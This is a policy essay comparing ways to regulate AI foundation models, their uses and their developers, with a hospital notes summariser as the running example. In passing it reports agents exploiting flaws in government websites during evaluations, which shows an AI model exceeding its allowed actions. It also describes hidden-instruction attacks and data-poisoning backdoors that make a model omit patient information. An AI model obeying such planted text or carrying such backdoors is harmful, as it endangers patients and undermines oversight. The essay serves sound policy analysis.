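In *Regulation Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Foundation Models*, Gaske (2023) asks what a government must give up to control the risks of shared models. He adapts a "trilemma" that the legal scholars Chris Brummer and Yesha Yadav developed for financial technology. According to the trilemma, regulators want to promote innovation, limit systemic risk and write clear rules, but can achieve only two of the three.

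| Goals secured | Resulting rules | What suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Low systemic risk and clear rules | Broad prohibitions | Innovation |
| Innovation and clear rules | Simple, light requirements | Control of systemic risk |
| Innovation and low systemic risk | A complicated set of rules and exemptions | Clarity |

Gaske uses "systemic risk" more broadly than the AI Act does. He means the disruption that spreads when many processes rely on a model working as expected, and it doesn't.

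He argues that competition between countries and between companies will push governments to favour innovation regardless, which leaves a choice between clear rules and control of systemic risk. He chooses control because so many products now inherit the biases and weaknesses of the same few models. He thinks a failure across nearly all of those products would do more damage than confusing rules.

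Yet Gaske prefers liability that grows with the technology over licences or mandatory approval. A model maker would have to pay for an injury that it could reasonably have prevented with a known technical advance. He compares this to the American "crashworthiness" doctrine, under which carmakers must take reasonable care to limit injuries in a collision, even though they cannot prevent every crash. If researchers found a dependable way to stop models obeying instructions hidden in documents, a maker that ignored it could owe damages to a patient harmed because its model obeyed such instructions.

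The trilemma is a useful rule of thumb, but it does not always hold. California's requirement to report critical incidents within 15 days is fairly clear, probably reduces risk a little and does not obviously hold back innovation. Gaske's preferred remedy also has a practical weakness, because an injured patient would have to show that the model caused the harm, and the Future of Life Institute expects flaws in foundation models to be impossible to trace once they have spread. Ritchie disagrees with Gaske about clarity because he expects a single model regulator to replace some of the overlapping rules that separate regulators would otherwise write.

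### What security rules would require of a model maker

Applied to security, these arguments lead to specific duties. EU law already imposes versions of several of these duties on the makers of the most capable models. The example of a notes summariser that runs on a model shared with many other products illustrates the purpose of each duty.

A regulator would first require the maker to protect the model's weights by limiting who can copy or change them, recording changes, and giving customers a way to verify that a downloaded file is genuine. This should prevent tampering, which could alter the summariser and every other product built on the same model at once. It should also prevent theft, since a thief could remove the safeguards from a stolen copy and use it for cyberattacks, or search it for weaknesses to exploit in the hospital's version.

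The maker would also have to record where its training data came from and screen it for poisoned material. According to research cited by Gaske, an attacker could plant a backdoor in future models by posting a few crafted sentences or snippets of code on public websites. A backdoor might make the summariser leave out a patient's drug allergies whenever a certain phrase appeared in the notes. The hospital's clinical tests would almost certainly miss it, because nobody would think to include the phrase. Screening can lower this risk but not remove it, because no one can closely read all the text used to train a large model.

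Before release, testers would attack the model by hiding instructions in documents, trying to extract confidential information, and checking whether it would help with a cyberattack. For the hospital, this is meant to stop someone from planting text in a patient's record that makes the summariser leave out a diagnosis or reveal another patient's data. The Future of Life Institute wants both company staff and outsiders to do this testing, and the business committee wants independent checks on companies' safety claims. The AI Now group warned against writing one narrow test into law, since companies could treat it as a formality.

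Some flaws will get through, so the maker would have to report serious incidents. Suppose one hospital discovers that a model update makes the summariser obey hidden instructions. Once the fault is reported, the model maker can repair it and the regulator can warn other customers before attackers reach them. One company's discovery could then protect the other 49 in the earlier example. But this works only if the hospital recognises that the model is at fault and tells somebody, and if the regulator passes the warning on.

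Britain may adopt part of this. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government amended its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October so that it could learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring. Smith, who criticises the amendment, says it would also let ministers inspect AI companies and require them to test their models. The bill would separately expand technology providers' duties to tell customers about serious incidents, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November.

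Reports and tests achieve little if nobody can act on them, so the business committee also wants a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. That power works for a model behind an online interface but comes too late once the weights are published, so the committee asks for stronger safeguards before any release that a company cannot reverse.

### Uses that the model maker did not foresee

Critics object that a company cannot be responsible for uses it knows nothing about. OpenAI did not design GPT-4 to summarise cardiology notes, and it cannot test the model for every job people might give it.

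Harris draws the opposite conclusion from the fact that nobody can list all of a model's uses: a law that depends on such a list will always have gaps. The security duties also require very little foresight, because a maker can guard its weights without knowing whether a hospital or a games studio will use them. A model that obeys hidden instructions is dangerous in either place.

Helberger and Diakopoulos accept that the risks of general-purpose models are impossible to predict, and propose regular monitoring instead. Their model is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to check repeatedly for harm to fundamental rights and society. They also oppose classifying every general-purpose system as high-risk just because someone might put it to a high-risk use. This would be the simplest way to make model makers responsible, but they say it could lead to serious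 over-regulation.

These replies work for security but much less well for other properties. No test at OpenAI can establish how many omissions are acceptable in a summary for a cardiologist, because that depends on how the cardiologist uses it. A better model might make fewer mistakes like the one in the San Diego heart-valve summary, but somebody still has to measure the error rate on real patients' notes and decide whether it is low enough. One upstream check can therefore replace many downstream checks only for properties that stay the same across uses.

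### A free pass for careless application makers

Strict rules on the underlying model might also make application makers complacent. A company could point to the model's safety tests, skip its own, and let the summariser open every patient's chart. Application makers might also take less care without meaning to if they believed the regulator had already dealt with the danger.

The leading advocates reply that they never proposed to exempt anyone from regulation. The AI Now group wanted regulation throughout the product cycle. Harris said Canada also needed laws for applications, and the Future of Life Institute accepts that application makers and deployers must reduce the risks of their own uses. Ritchie wants model rules to supplement Britain's existing rules for uses. The human rights committee would ban the most dangerous uses, and *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott,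 2026) reports that the committee wants to regulate the entire supply chain.

That answers the objection in principle, but the EU has postponed most duties for high-risk uses, so application makers for now face much lighter requirements than the AI Act's full text contains. Regulating application makers alone also carries risks. In one game-theory model, a weak safety standard that applies only to them can make products less safe.

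The reply also changes the advocates' proposal. If application makers keep all their present duties, stricter rules for models add to the total burden instead of moving it. Ritchie believes model rules could still reduce the overall burden, because one requirement for the model maker would save many companies from repeating the same work. For that to happen, regulators would have to let application makers rely on the model maker's test results for some properties, such as resistance to jailbreaking, while still requiring them to test everything that depends on their own product and its users.

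## The case for regulating by use

If application makers could rely on a model maker's test results for some properties, regulators would have to decide which properties. Supporters of use-based regulation think the list would be short. In their view, harm depends mostly on the product built around a model, the people using it and the setting, so the law should regulate those.

Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, compares a model to an electric motor. The same motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and Computing and Society's *How should AI be regulated?* explains that he would regulate those products rather than the motor. Similarly, one model might summarise chapters for a novelist and heart scans for a cardiologist. An omission might waste an afternoon of the novelist's time, but it could lead the cardiologist's patient to miss a necessary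 operation.

### Safety depends on context

The best-known version of this argument is *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published in AI as Normal Technology. They use the example of phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful file or link. The email may say only that a deadline is close and the details are attached, which an honest colleague could also write. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never receives, so the only sure way to stop the model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing any emails.

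Better training would not let a model recognise misuse when the request does not reveal the user's intent. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious links, for example, work whether a person or a model wrote the message. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, a letter from DeepLearning.AI, makes the same point about fake reviews. A spammer and a satisfied customer can ask a model for help in identical terms, and the US Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake reviews does not target model makers.

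The essay makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse, and they think the argument is weaker for bias, accidents and instructions hidden in documents. They also accept that studying models makes sense when the concern is people relying on bad medical advice. These exceptions include much of what could go wrong with a hospital summariser. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

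The phishing example also fits less well when an agent chooses the victim, writes the message and takes over the account, because that agent has most of the context that a model drafting one email lacks.

Testing before release has a related weakness. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that regulators would have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools that did not exist when they certified the model. It proposes continuous evaluation in real use instead. After several years of building a system of AI agents to value companies, Dhar and Sedoc (2026) similarly conclude in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* that it is practically impossible to guarantee how a model will behave. They want legislation and monitoring by companies to focus on how people use AI and the consequences of that use.

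However, their opening example, in which Anthropic's agents exploited flaws in government websites, does not suit their conclusion. According to Anthropic's October 2026 report, this happened during the company's own evaluations and internal use. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) argues that the problem with similar incidents that summer was inadequate testing procedures at the AI companies, before any outsider had access to the models.

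### Published weights and free speech

John deVadoss, a technologist, opposed licensing models in a 2026 essay for IEEE Spectrum, partly because nobody can recall published weights. Copies cost almost nothing to make, so he argued that licensing would burden the companies that obey it while others worked around it from abroad.

Rules on use can still reach an organisation that runs a downloaded model. Belgian authorities, for example, could order a Brussels hospital to stop using Qwen3-235B on patients. Such orders work because hospitals and banks can lose their licences, but they would not stop a criminal running the same model at home.

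The second argument is about free speech and applies only in the United States. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A law that required permission to publish a model might therefore be unconstitutional. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the government may restrict code for what it does. Neither case involved model weights, which are numbers produced by training that hardly anyone can read.

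Even if courts did protect weights as speech, many model-based rules would probably survive, because the speech argument is mainly an objection to licences and bans. A duty to guard unpublished weights against theft, for example, does not stop a developer from publishing them.

### Existing regulators and existing laws

Use-based regulation can also draw on what specialist regulators already know, whereas a new AI regulator would have to learn fields such as aviation and lending from the beginning. Aviation authorities grade software by the consequences of its failure, so code that could bring down an aircraft needs far more evidence of safety than code that runs seat-back entertainment. American credit law requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, whether a loan officer or an algorithm made the decision.

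Willison (2024) quotes Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, who says that the creator of a model cannot prevent every harmful use, just as the developer of a web browser or word processor cannot. Howard would regulate AI in areas such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. He fears that if creators were liable for every misuse, only big businesses with large legal teams could afford to make general-purpose tools.

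The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a financial interest in light rules for model makers because it invests in AI companies, also favors regulating how AI is used rather than how it is developed. Writing for the firm, Perault (2025) says in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that American law left the basic protocols of the internet alone and regulated the browsers and websites built on them. Similarly, he says, the law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers. He thinks existing laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection already cover most harmful uses of AI, though prosecutors may need technical training to enforce them.

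The comparisons of AI models to internet protocols and hammers are both imperfect. An internet protocol is a published standard, while a model behind an online interface is a service that one company runs and can change overnight. A hammer's maker can be liable if the head flies off in normal use, and a summariser that leaves out a drug allergy is more like that defective hammer than like a hammer used in an assault.

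Perault's proposal also relies heavily on laws that punish bad conduct, as opposed to laws that add duties for particular uses of AI. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, explains the distinction in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. Conduct rules prohibit fraud whatever tool the fraudster uses, while use rules require lawmakers to specify in advance what people may do with AI. His example of a use rule is the EU's ban on using AI to infer people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. GPT-4o could guess a person's mood through a phone camera, so Ball asked whether ChatGPT had become unlawful in European classrooms. Teachers are allowed to make the same guess by looking at a pupil's face.

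Conduct rules avoid that sort of puzzle, but they mostly apply after the harm is done, and a hospital summary that misleads a doctor may not involve a crime. Perault's position is therefore stronger if it includes some duties for high-risk uses that apply before any harm occurs.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, doubt that existing laws are adequate for regulating AI. They compare relying on these laws to making hasty fixes in software, which make each later change harder. They argue that American lawmakers never properly regulated the data, cloud and search markets that AI now depends on, and that stretching laws written for other industries makes the problem worse. They want Congress to create a new expert agency. That agency could still regulate AI by its use, so their criticism is of relying on existing law rather than of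 regulating by use.

### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

The argument for regulating by use had its most prominent success in September 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of at least $100 million. It would have required their developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", meaning disasters with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

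In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He argued that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them, while smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He thought the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

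Newsom's point about small models is a fair criticism of a size threshold. His point about basic functions is weaker, because the bill's duties fell on developers and concerned catastrophes. A company using a large model to write children's stories would not have needed a safety plan for that use. Newsom also did not reject all rules for models. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold.

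### Five tiers of use

DeVadoss's essay offers an alternative to licensing models. He sorts uses into five tiers and increases the duties with the risk.

| Tier | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Open-ended chat, creative writing | Disclose that it is AI, publish a use policy, let users report problems |
| Low risk | Drafting and summarising | Simple disclosure, basic care with data |
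| Moderate risk | Screening applicants for jobs, benefits or loans | Written risk assessment, meaningful human oversight |
| High impact | Clinical decision support, critical infrastructure | Tests for the specific use, continuous monitoring, incident reports and sometimes official authorisation |
| Hazardous | Imitating voices to defeat security checks | Licensed sites and verified operators; a ban where the main purpose is unlawful |

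Summarising is normally low risk in this scheme, but summarising a patient's record to guide treatment would belong in the high-impact tier, even if the model were the same.

DeVadoss would enforce the tiers at the points where AI products reach customers and take payment. App stores and business marketplaces could refuse products that lacked the required tests, payment companies could stop processing their sales, and insurers could decline to cover them. Cloud companies and AI platforms could limit access to risky capabilities. This last measure would again involve some model makers. OpenAI, for example, runs the interface through which application makers reach its models, so it would have to find out what its customers were doing before it could decide which tier applied.

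Some academics would likewise regulate use and impact, but they want rules to cover the whole chain of risk around a use. They would rely only sparingly on technical measures such as training compute. The chain includes steps that don't involve AI. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that someone making a biological weapon must obtain materials, grow the pathogen safely and spread it. A government could make each step harder whichever model the person consulted. On this view, a model maker is one of many parties involved, and it might still have duties if it could prevent the harm more easily than anyone else.

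### How the FDA judges a medical product

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long regulated medical products by their use. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. The maker states this intended use, which helps determine the device's risk class and the evidence the maker must supply.

A general-purpose model usually falls outside FDA's remit until someone builds a medical product with it. The agency's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) describes two products that could share a model. One identifies tumour tissue in a biopsy image, and the other is a chatbot that discusses the image and the pathology report. Their intended uses differ, so they may need different evidence.

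The method works well when the product has a fixed set of outputs. In *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, Hall (2026) reported in September that the FDA had cleared a tool derived from a foundation model trained on many chest X-rays. The tool helps detect and locate lung nodules, collapsed lungs and other abnormalities. Testers can compare its answers with experts' labels for the same X-rays, much as they would for a narrow tool.

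Systems that produce open-ended text are harder to test. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by September 2026, but none that used generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images. While the sepsis alarm returns a score between 0 and 100, a summariser accepts almost any note and can produce almost any sentence, so a representative sample of its inputs and outputs may be too large to test. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA acknowledges this problem.

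The intended use can also be unclear. If a summariser lets doctors ask follow-up questions, one will eventually ask for a diagnosis. The 2024 FDA paper warns that the agency may struggle to classify a device's risk if the intended use is not well defined. It also lists help with clinical documentation among the administrative functions that may fall outside device rules, so a notes summariser could avoid review altogether if the FDA classified it as administrative.

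Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, says that most generative AI tools in health care are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" by sticking to administrative work. General chatbots are also outside the agency's purview, even though nearly a quarter of language-model users in one survey had used the models for mental health. Regulation based on a maker's stated purpose has difficulty with products that people use for medical purposes the maker never advertised.

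### The FDA's latest position

*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, contains FDA's most recent proposals. The agency would evaluate the finished product that doctors or patients use, not the foundation model alone. It would judge risk on two scales, one for what the product does, from offering information to acting without supervision, and one for how badly a wrong output could hurt someone.

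The FDA is considering something like a doctor's licensing process instead of trying to test every possible input. A product would first take standard tests of clinical knowledge and safety, then face checks closer to practice, such as "shadow deployment", in which it runs alongside normal care without affecting patients. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) considers these methods reasonable but thinks they are essentially the testing that device makers already do, under new names. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz says the agency has been reluctant to make that trade in the past.

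The paper concedes that assessing the finished product is not always enough. A device maker may know little about a model it licenses, and the model can change after approval. The FDA therefore suggests that model makers could voluntarily send it confidential files about their models. MedTech Dive compares this to how the maker of a gel capsule for medicines can tell the FDA what is in it without telling the drug company. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to prove its product safe and effective. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* adds that monitoring after approval may have to cover the underlying model.

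The FDA's discussion paper does not change the rules or settle whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal guidance could be months or years away. Comments closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500, with conflicting advice. According to Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026), groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, because they believe a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it.

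### A job advert in Texas

The FDA deals with one sector and has decades of experience deciding what counts as a medical device, but a general law on AI uses has to define high-risk uses across the whole economy. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that such laws can become more burdensome than rules for models, because they cover far more people and activities. They would rather regulate the large companies that develop the most advanced AI.

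Their main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas considered until March 2025. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that made decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to services such as banking and health care or opportunities such as jobs. The duties would have applied to developers, distributors and business users of both narrow and general-purpose AI. Proposals with the same basic framework had appeared in at least a dozen states.

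The difficulty was the word "decision", which Ball and Ramakrishnan read as covering anything that could materially affect the outcome, including small choices made along the way. Suppose an employer advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm determines who sees the advert, which affects who applies, so posting it might require an impact assessment. Using a chatbot to help write the job description might also require one, if its version differed meaningfully from what the employer would have written. The employer would avoid the requirement only if a judge found this reading absurd.

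Their example is flawed because the employer is a small business, and by their own account the bill exempted business users that the federal government classifies as small. The example works better with a larger company. It also shows only what the text might have meant, since Texas dropped the bill before any court could interpret it.

In this example, helping to write a job description is usually harmless, but choosing who sees the advert can exclude people without their knowledge. In 2022, Meta settled a case in which the US Justice Department accused it of discriminating through the algorithms that decided which users saw housing adverts. A legislator might reasonably want to cover such algorithms, but the platform is the obvious company to assess them, rather than every employer that posts a vacancy.

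Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that a model's users can rarely detect or fix faults that arose in training. A company might complete a long impact assessment without discovering that the model it uses sometimes deceives people. It makes little sense to give users the job of preventing an AI system from defrauding them.

### Would a narrower definition help?

A narrower definition would fix most of the problem in Texas. A law could cover only systems that make or largely determine a decision about a particular person, such as whether to interview an applicant or approve a loan. It would then not cover drafting an advert. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves accept that impact assessments could be reasonable for AI that decides loan applications or health insurance claims. The EU's high-risk list already exempts some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks.

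Lawmakers could also put the main duties on companies that sell AI for a listed purpose. A company selling software to rank job applicants would have to test it, but an employer using an ordinary chatbot for many office tasks would not have to assess each task. The employer would take on more duties only if it turned the chatbot into a tool for selecting applicants.

However, a narrow definition might exclude products that influence decisions without making them. A doctor reads the summary produced by Epic's notes summariser and then chooses the treatment, so a law limited to final decisions might not cover the summariser, even when it describes a severe heart condition as moderate. HB 1709's broad wording would probably have covered it. The FDA's two scales handle both cases better because they measure how much harm a wrong output could do and how much the product does without supervision.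 By that test, a draft job advert needs very little scrutiny and a clinical summary needs much more, although somebody still has to place each product on the scales.

Any list of uses will have gaps, as Harris argued, and a narrow list will have more than a broad one. Regulators could add new uses as they appear, but probably only after some harm had occurred.

A better definition would not help with faults from training either. A use-based regulator can refuse to approve a summariser until its maker supplies evidence about the underlying model, but that maker can supply only what it has or can obtain. The FDA's proposed files would help if model makers chose to submit them. If they declined, the agency could keep the summariser off the market. Lawmakers could instead require the files, but that would put a duty on the model maker.

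## The case for regulating large developers or critical suppliers instead

Some approaches regulate companies instead of models or uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who criticised the Texas bill, would regulate the large companies that develop the most advanced AI, selecting them by how much they spend, whatever models they are training at the time. Financial regulators in the EU and the UK already supervise certain suppliers, selected by how much banks and insurers rely on them, whether or not they sell AI.

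### A trigger of $1 billion a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan call their approach entity-based regulation. Their sample statute would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on a defined kind of AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to do so in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and lawmakers could choose another amount or count only spending on computing power. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier of AI, so a regulator would have few companies to watch.

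Under the sample wording, the $1 billion includes only research on models that are trained on large and varied data and intended to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people do, or better. A company could therefore spend $1 billion a year on narrow medical software and stay outside the law. The trigger still depends partly on generality, but instead of classifying each model, a regulator would judge the purpose of a company's research programme, which is unlikely to be a borderline case at that size.

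Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer regulating large developers, identified by their spending, to setting a threshold for training compute, which they expect to become a poor guide to risk. The leading companies change more slowly than their models do, and legislators without technical training can understand a company's budget more easily than its training methods. A high spending threshold also exempts start-ups.

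The trigger determines who must comply, but lawmakers would still have to decide what to require. Light rules might have companies regularly disclose their safety tests and any dangerous abilities they had found. Heavy rules might have inspectors watch AI labs as closely as they watch nuclear power stations. Intermediate rules might require a company to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or to consult outside auditors before its riskiest decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose among these options, and say they might disagree with each other about them.

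They also describe a hybrid, in which training one large model subjects a company to rules about its wider conduct. California's SB 53 is close to this, since a company that crosses the law's compute threshold must also protect whistleblowers.

### Banks and medicines

The proposal borrows from American financial law, which imposes different requirements on institutions according to features such as their size. American drug law mainly regulates individual products. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this difference makes sense. Drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, and a company can rarely make a medicine more dangerous after shipping it. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

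A model offered online resembles the bank's service, because the maker can change it at any time and must keep defending it against new attacks. Published weights are more like the shipped medicine, because the maker cannot change copies that others have downloaded, such as the copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on the Brussels hospital's server. The comparison with banks therefore gives less support for continuously supervising a company that only publishes models for download, although such a company could still mishandle its unreleased work.

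### Risks that rules for models can miss

Ball and Ramakrishnan give three examples in which the failure is in how a company runs itself. In the first, a foreign government steals the company's secret method for training powerful models and uses it to build its own models. The company may have guarded the weights of every existing model perfectly, so it has broken no rule about protecting them. In the second, the company hires someone without proper checks, and that employee sabotages the internal systems meant to keep its models safe. In the third, the company quietly abolishes an internal safeguard against such risks.

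A company can also use a powerful model without releasing it. In another example, a developer uses its model to make money on the financial markets. The danger depends partly on the trading strategy, the staff in charge and the other systems connected to the model, some of which might contain smaller models that fall below any compute threshold. Two models can also be riskier together than apart, for example if one can carry out long tasks by itself and a weaker one has dangerous biological knowledge.

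Internal use is a practical problem for the EU because the AI Act excludes unreleased research models, so it may not cover some of the 2026 hacking incidents. An entity-based law would avoid the dispute over whether those incidents are covered, because it would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic both before and after they release a model.

Regulating developers would also avoid disputes about what counts as a new model. Companies often build a new system by fine-tuning or combining old models, so a law that requires a report for every new model has to define when the result counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have companies report at regular intervals on everything they are training, storing or offering to customers, with extra reports before major decisions.

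Lawmakers could close some of these gaps without giving up model-based rules. SB 53, for example, already requires large developers to explain how they secure the weights of unreleased models. The case for entity-based regulation is strongest for risks that lawmakers cannot easily connect to a particular model, such as the theft of a training method.

Ball and Ramakrishnan say they do not consider how to regulate narrow AI, such as systems that process insurance claims, classify images or recognise faces, and they accept that some uses may need laws of their own. Their proposal is therefore an alternative to model-based rules for the most advanced AI. A government that adopted it would still have to decide whether and how to regulate narrow systems such as sepsis alarms.

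### How the EU supervises suppliers to finance

Ball and Ramakrishnan also compare AI companies with large banks because a failure at either could spread. An attack on one widely used AI system could disrupt businesses and government agencies across the economy. But a company's research budget does not measure how many organisations rely on that company. Financial regulators have tried to measure that reliance directly.

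The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It lets the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets designate technology suppliers as critical. *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), an announcement from the securities authority, ESMA, describes the process. The authorities collect the registers that financial firms keep of their contracts for technology services. They then assess with national regulators which suppliers are critical, and notify those that appear to qualify. A supplier can object in writing before the final decision.

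CeFPro Connect, a publication for risk managers, lists the assessment's four criteria: how much damage a large outage could do across the financial system, how important the institutions that rely on the supplier are, how concentrated that reliance is, and how hard the service is to replace. DORA also counts indirect reliance through subcontractors, so a supplier can qualify without selling directly to a bank. It makes no difference whether the supplier's technology is general-purpose or narrow.

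One of the three authorities becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It assesses how the supplier manages risks to its services, and it can demand information from the supplier, inspect it and issue recommendations. A supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection faces a penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it fails to comply, for up to six months.

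A supplier that rejects a recommendation does not face that penalty, but it must explain its refusal, and the overseer can make the refusal public. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial firms to stop using the service. These powers have had little testing. PwC Legal's *EU supervisors 2025 annual reports* (2026) found in July that the authorities had not yet taken enforcement action against any designated supplier.

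### The British version

In the UK the Treasury designates suppliers as critical. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) usually recommend a supplier, although the Treasury can act without a recommendation. According to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*, the test is whether disruption to the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury considers how important the services are to essential financial activities and how many firms use them, and it consults the supplier. It can remove a designation.

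The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025 but bind a supplier only after designation. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* explains that designated suppliers must follow six fundamental rules, including acting with integrity, taking due care and dealing openly with regulators. These rules are similar to the broad principles that already apply to financial firms. More detailed rules require a supplier to map the people, technology and subcontractors behind each important service, control changes to the service, rehearse for severe disruption and report serious incidents.

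Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026) notes that the resilience rules cover only the systemic services a designated company provides to UK finance, not the rest of its business. Within those limits, British regulators can directly order a supplier to take a particular step or restrict the services it sells to financial firms, whereas EU overseers can only recommend changes.

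Under both regimes, a bank is still responsible for choosing its suppliers carefully and planning for their failure. If lawmakers copied this arrangement for hospitals, a hospital would keep its own duties even when regulators supervised its suppliers.

### No specialist AI company is on the EU list

The EU authorities' first list, published in November 2025, names 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg and SAP. The UK designated its first four suppliers in July 2026, all businesses belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that five more in November brought the total to nine. One of the five, BlackRock, is best known as an asset manager, but it also sells Aladdin, software that many other investors use to manage risk.

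Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the EU list. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are on it and also make AI models, but they were already major suppliers of cloud computing to banks. A bank that uses Google's Gemini through Google Cloud may get some benefit from the existing supervision, while a bank that buys directly from OpenAI gets none.

*European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December said specialist AI developers were likely to meet DORA's criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the regime. The officials gave no timetable.

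Until then, pressure on model makers comes mostly through their customers. In July the three EU authorities issued a statement on how financial firms should manage the technology risks of the most advanced AI models. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) advises suppliers to expect more scrutiny of their security and subcontractors, because banks will pass on DORA's requirements in their contracts. A large bank may have the bargaining power to do this, but a small insurer probably does not.

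The EU also has limited power over foreign suppliers. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators could still have limited control over cloud providers, even though the Dora list names some of their EU subsidiaries. Regulators would face the same difficulty with model makers, since an EU subsidiary may sell a model that its parent company trains and changes in California.

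### Applying both triggers to a hospital

The $1 billion trigger would almost certainly cover OpenAI, which made the model in Epic's notes summariser, but probably not Epic itself. The sepsis alarm is a narrow system, so money spent on it would not count, and writing a prompt for someone else's model is hardly the kind of research the sample statute describes. Epic's Curiosity models are harder to classify because they can answer many questions, but only about medicine.

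Even for the summariser, entity-based rules would cover only part of the problem. They might require OpenAI to guard its training methods and vet its staff, but they would not require anyone to check whether a summary describes a narrowed heart valve correctly.

Health care could instead adopt a version of the test for critical suppliers. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would go partway by letting regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services, including health care, and impose security duties on them. A fuller version, modelled on DORA, would require every hospital to register its AI products and the models inside them. The regulator would then apply the four criteria to each supplier.

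The sepsis alarm alone would make Epic a strong candidate for designation. The updated version runs in 731 hospitals and monitors patients for a condition in which delay can be fatal. It is also hard to replace because it works inside Epic's record system, which a hospital cannot change quickly. The summariser would strengthen the case for designating Epic, and could also make OpenAI a candidate if the registers listed subcontractors. OpenAI might not qualify at first, because doctors can still read the original notes if the summariser stops working. That may become harder once a hospital has planned its staffing around the time the tool saves.

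| Component | $1 billion spending trigger | Hospital supplier test |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis alarm | Misses Epic | Probably covers Epic |
| Epic's design of the notes summariser | Misses Epic | Probably covers Epic |
| GPT-4 inside the summariser | Covers OpenAI | Could cover OpenAI |
| Qwen3-235B in the Brussels hospital | Depends on Alibaba's spending and the law's reach abroad | Probably misses Alibaba unless many hospitals use its models |
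| A powerful model that its maker uses only internally | Covers the maker if it spends enough | Misses the maker |

The regulator would also find it hard to track the Brussels hospital's use of Qwen. DORA's registers record contracts for services, but a hospital that downloads free weights has no such contract with the model's developer. Hundreds of hospitals could come to rely on Qwen without Alibaba appearing in any of their registers, unless the law also required them to list downloaded models.

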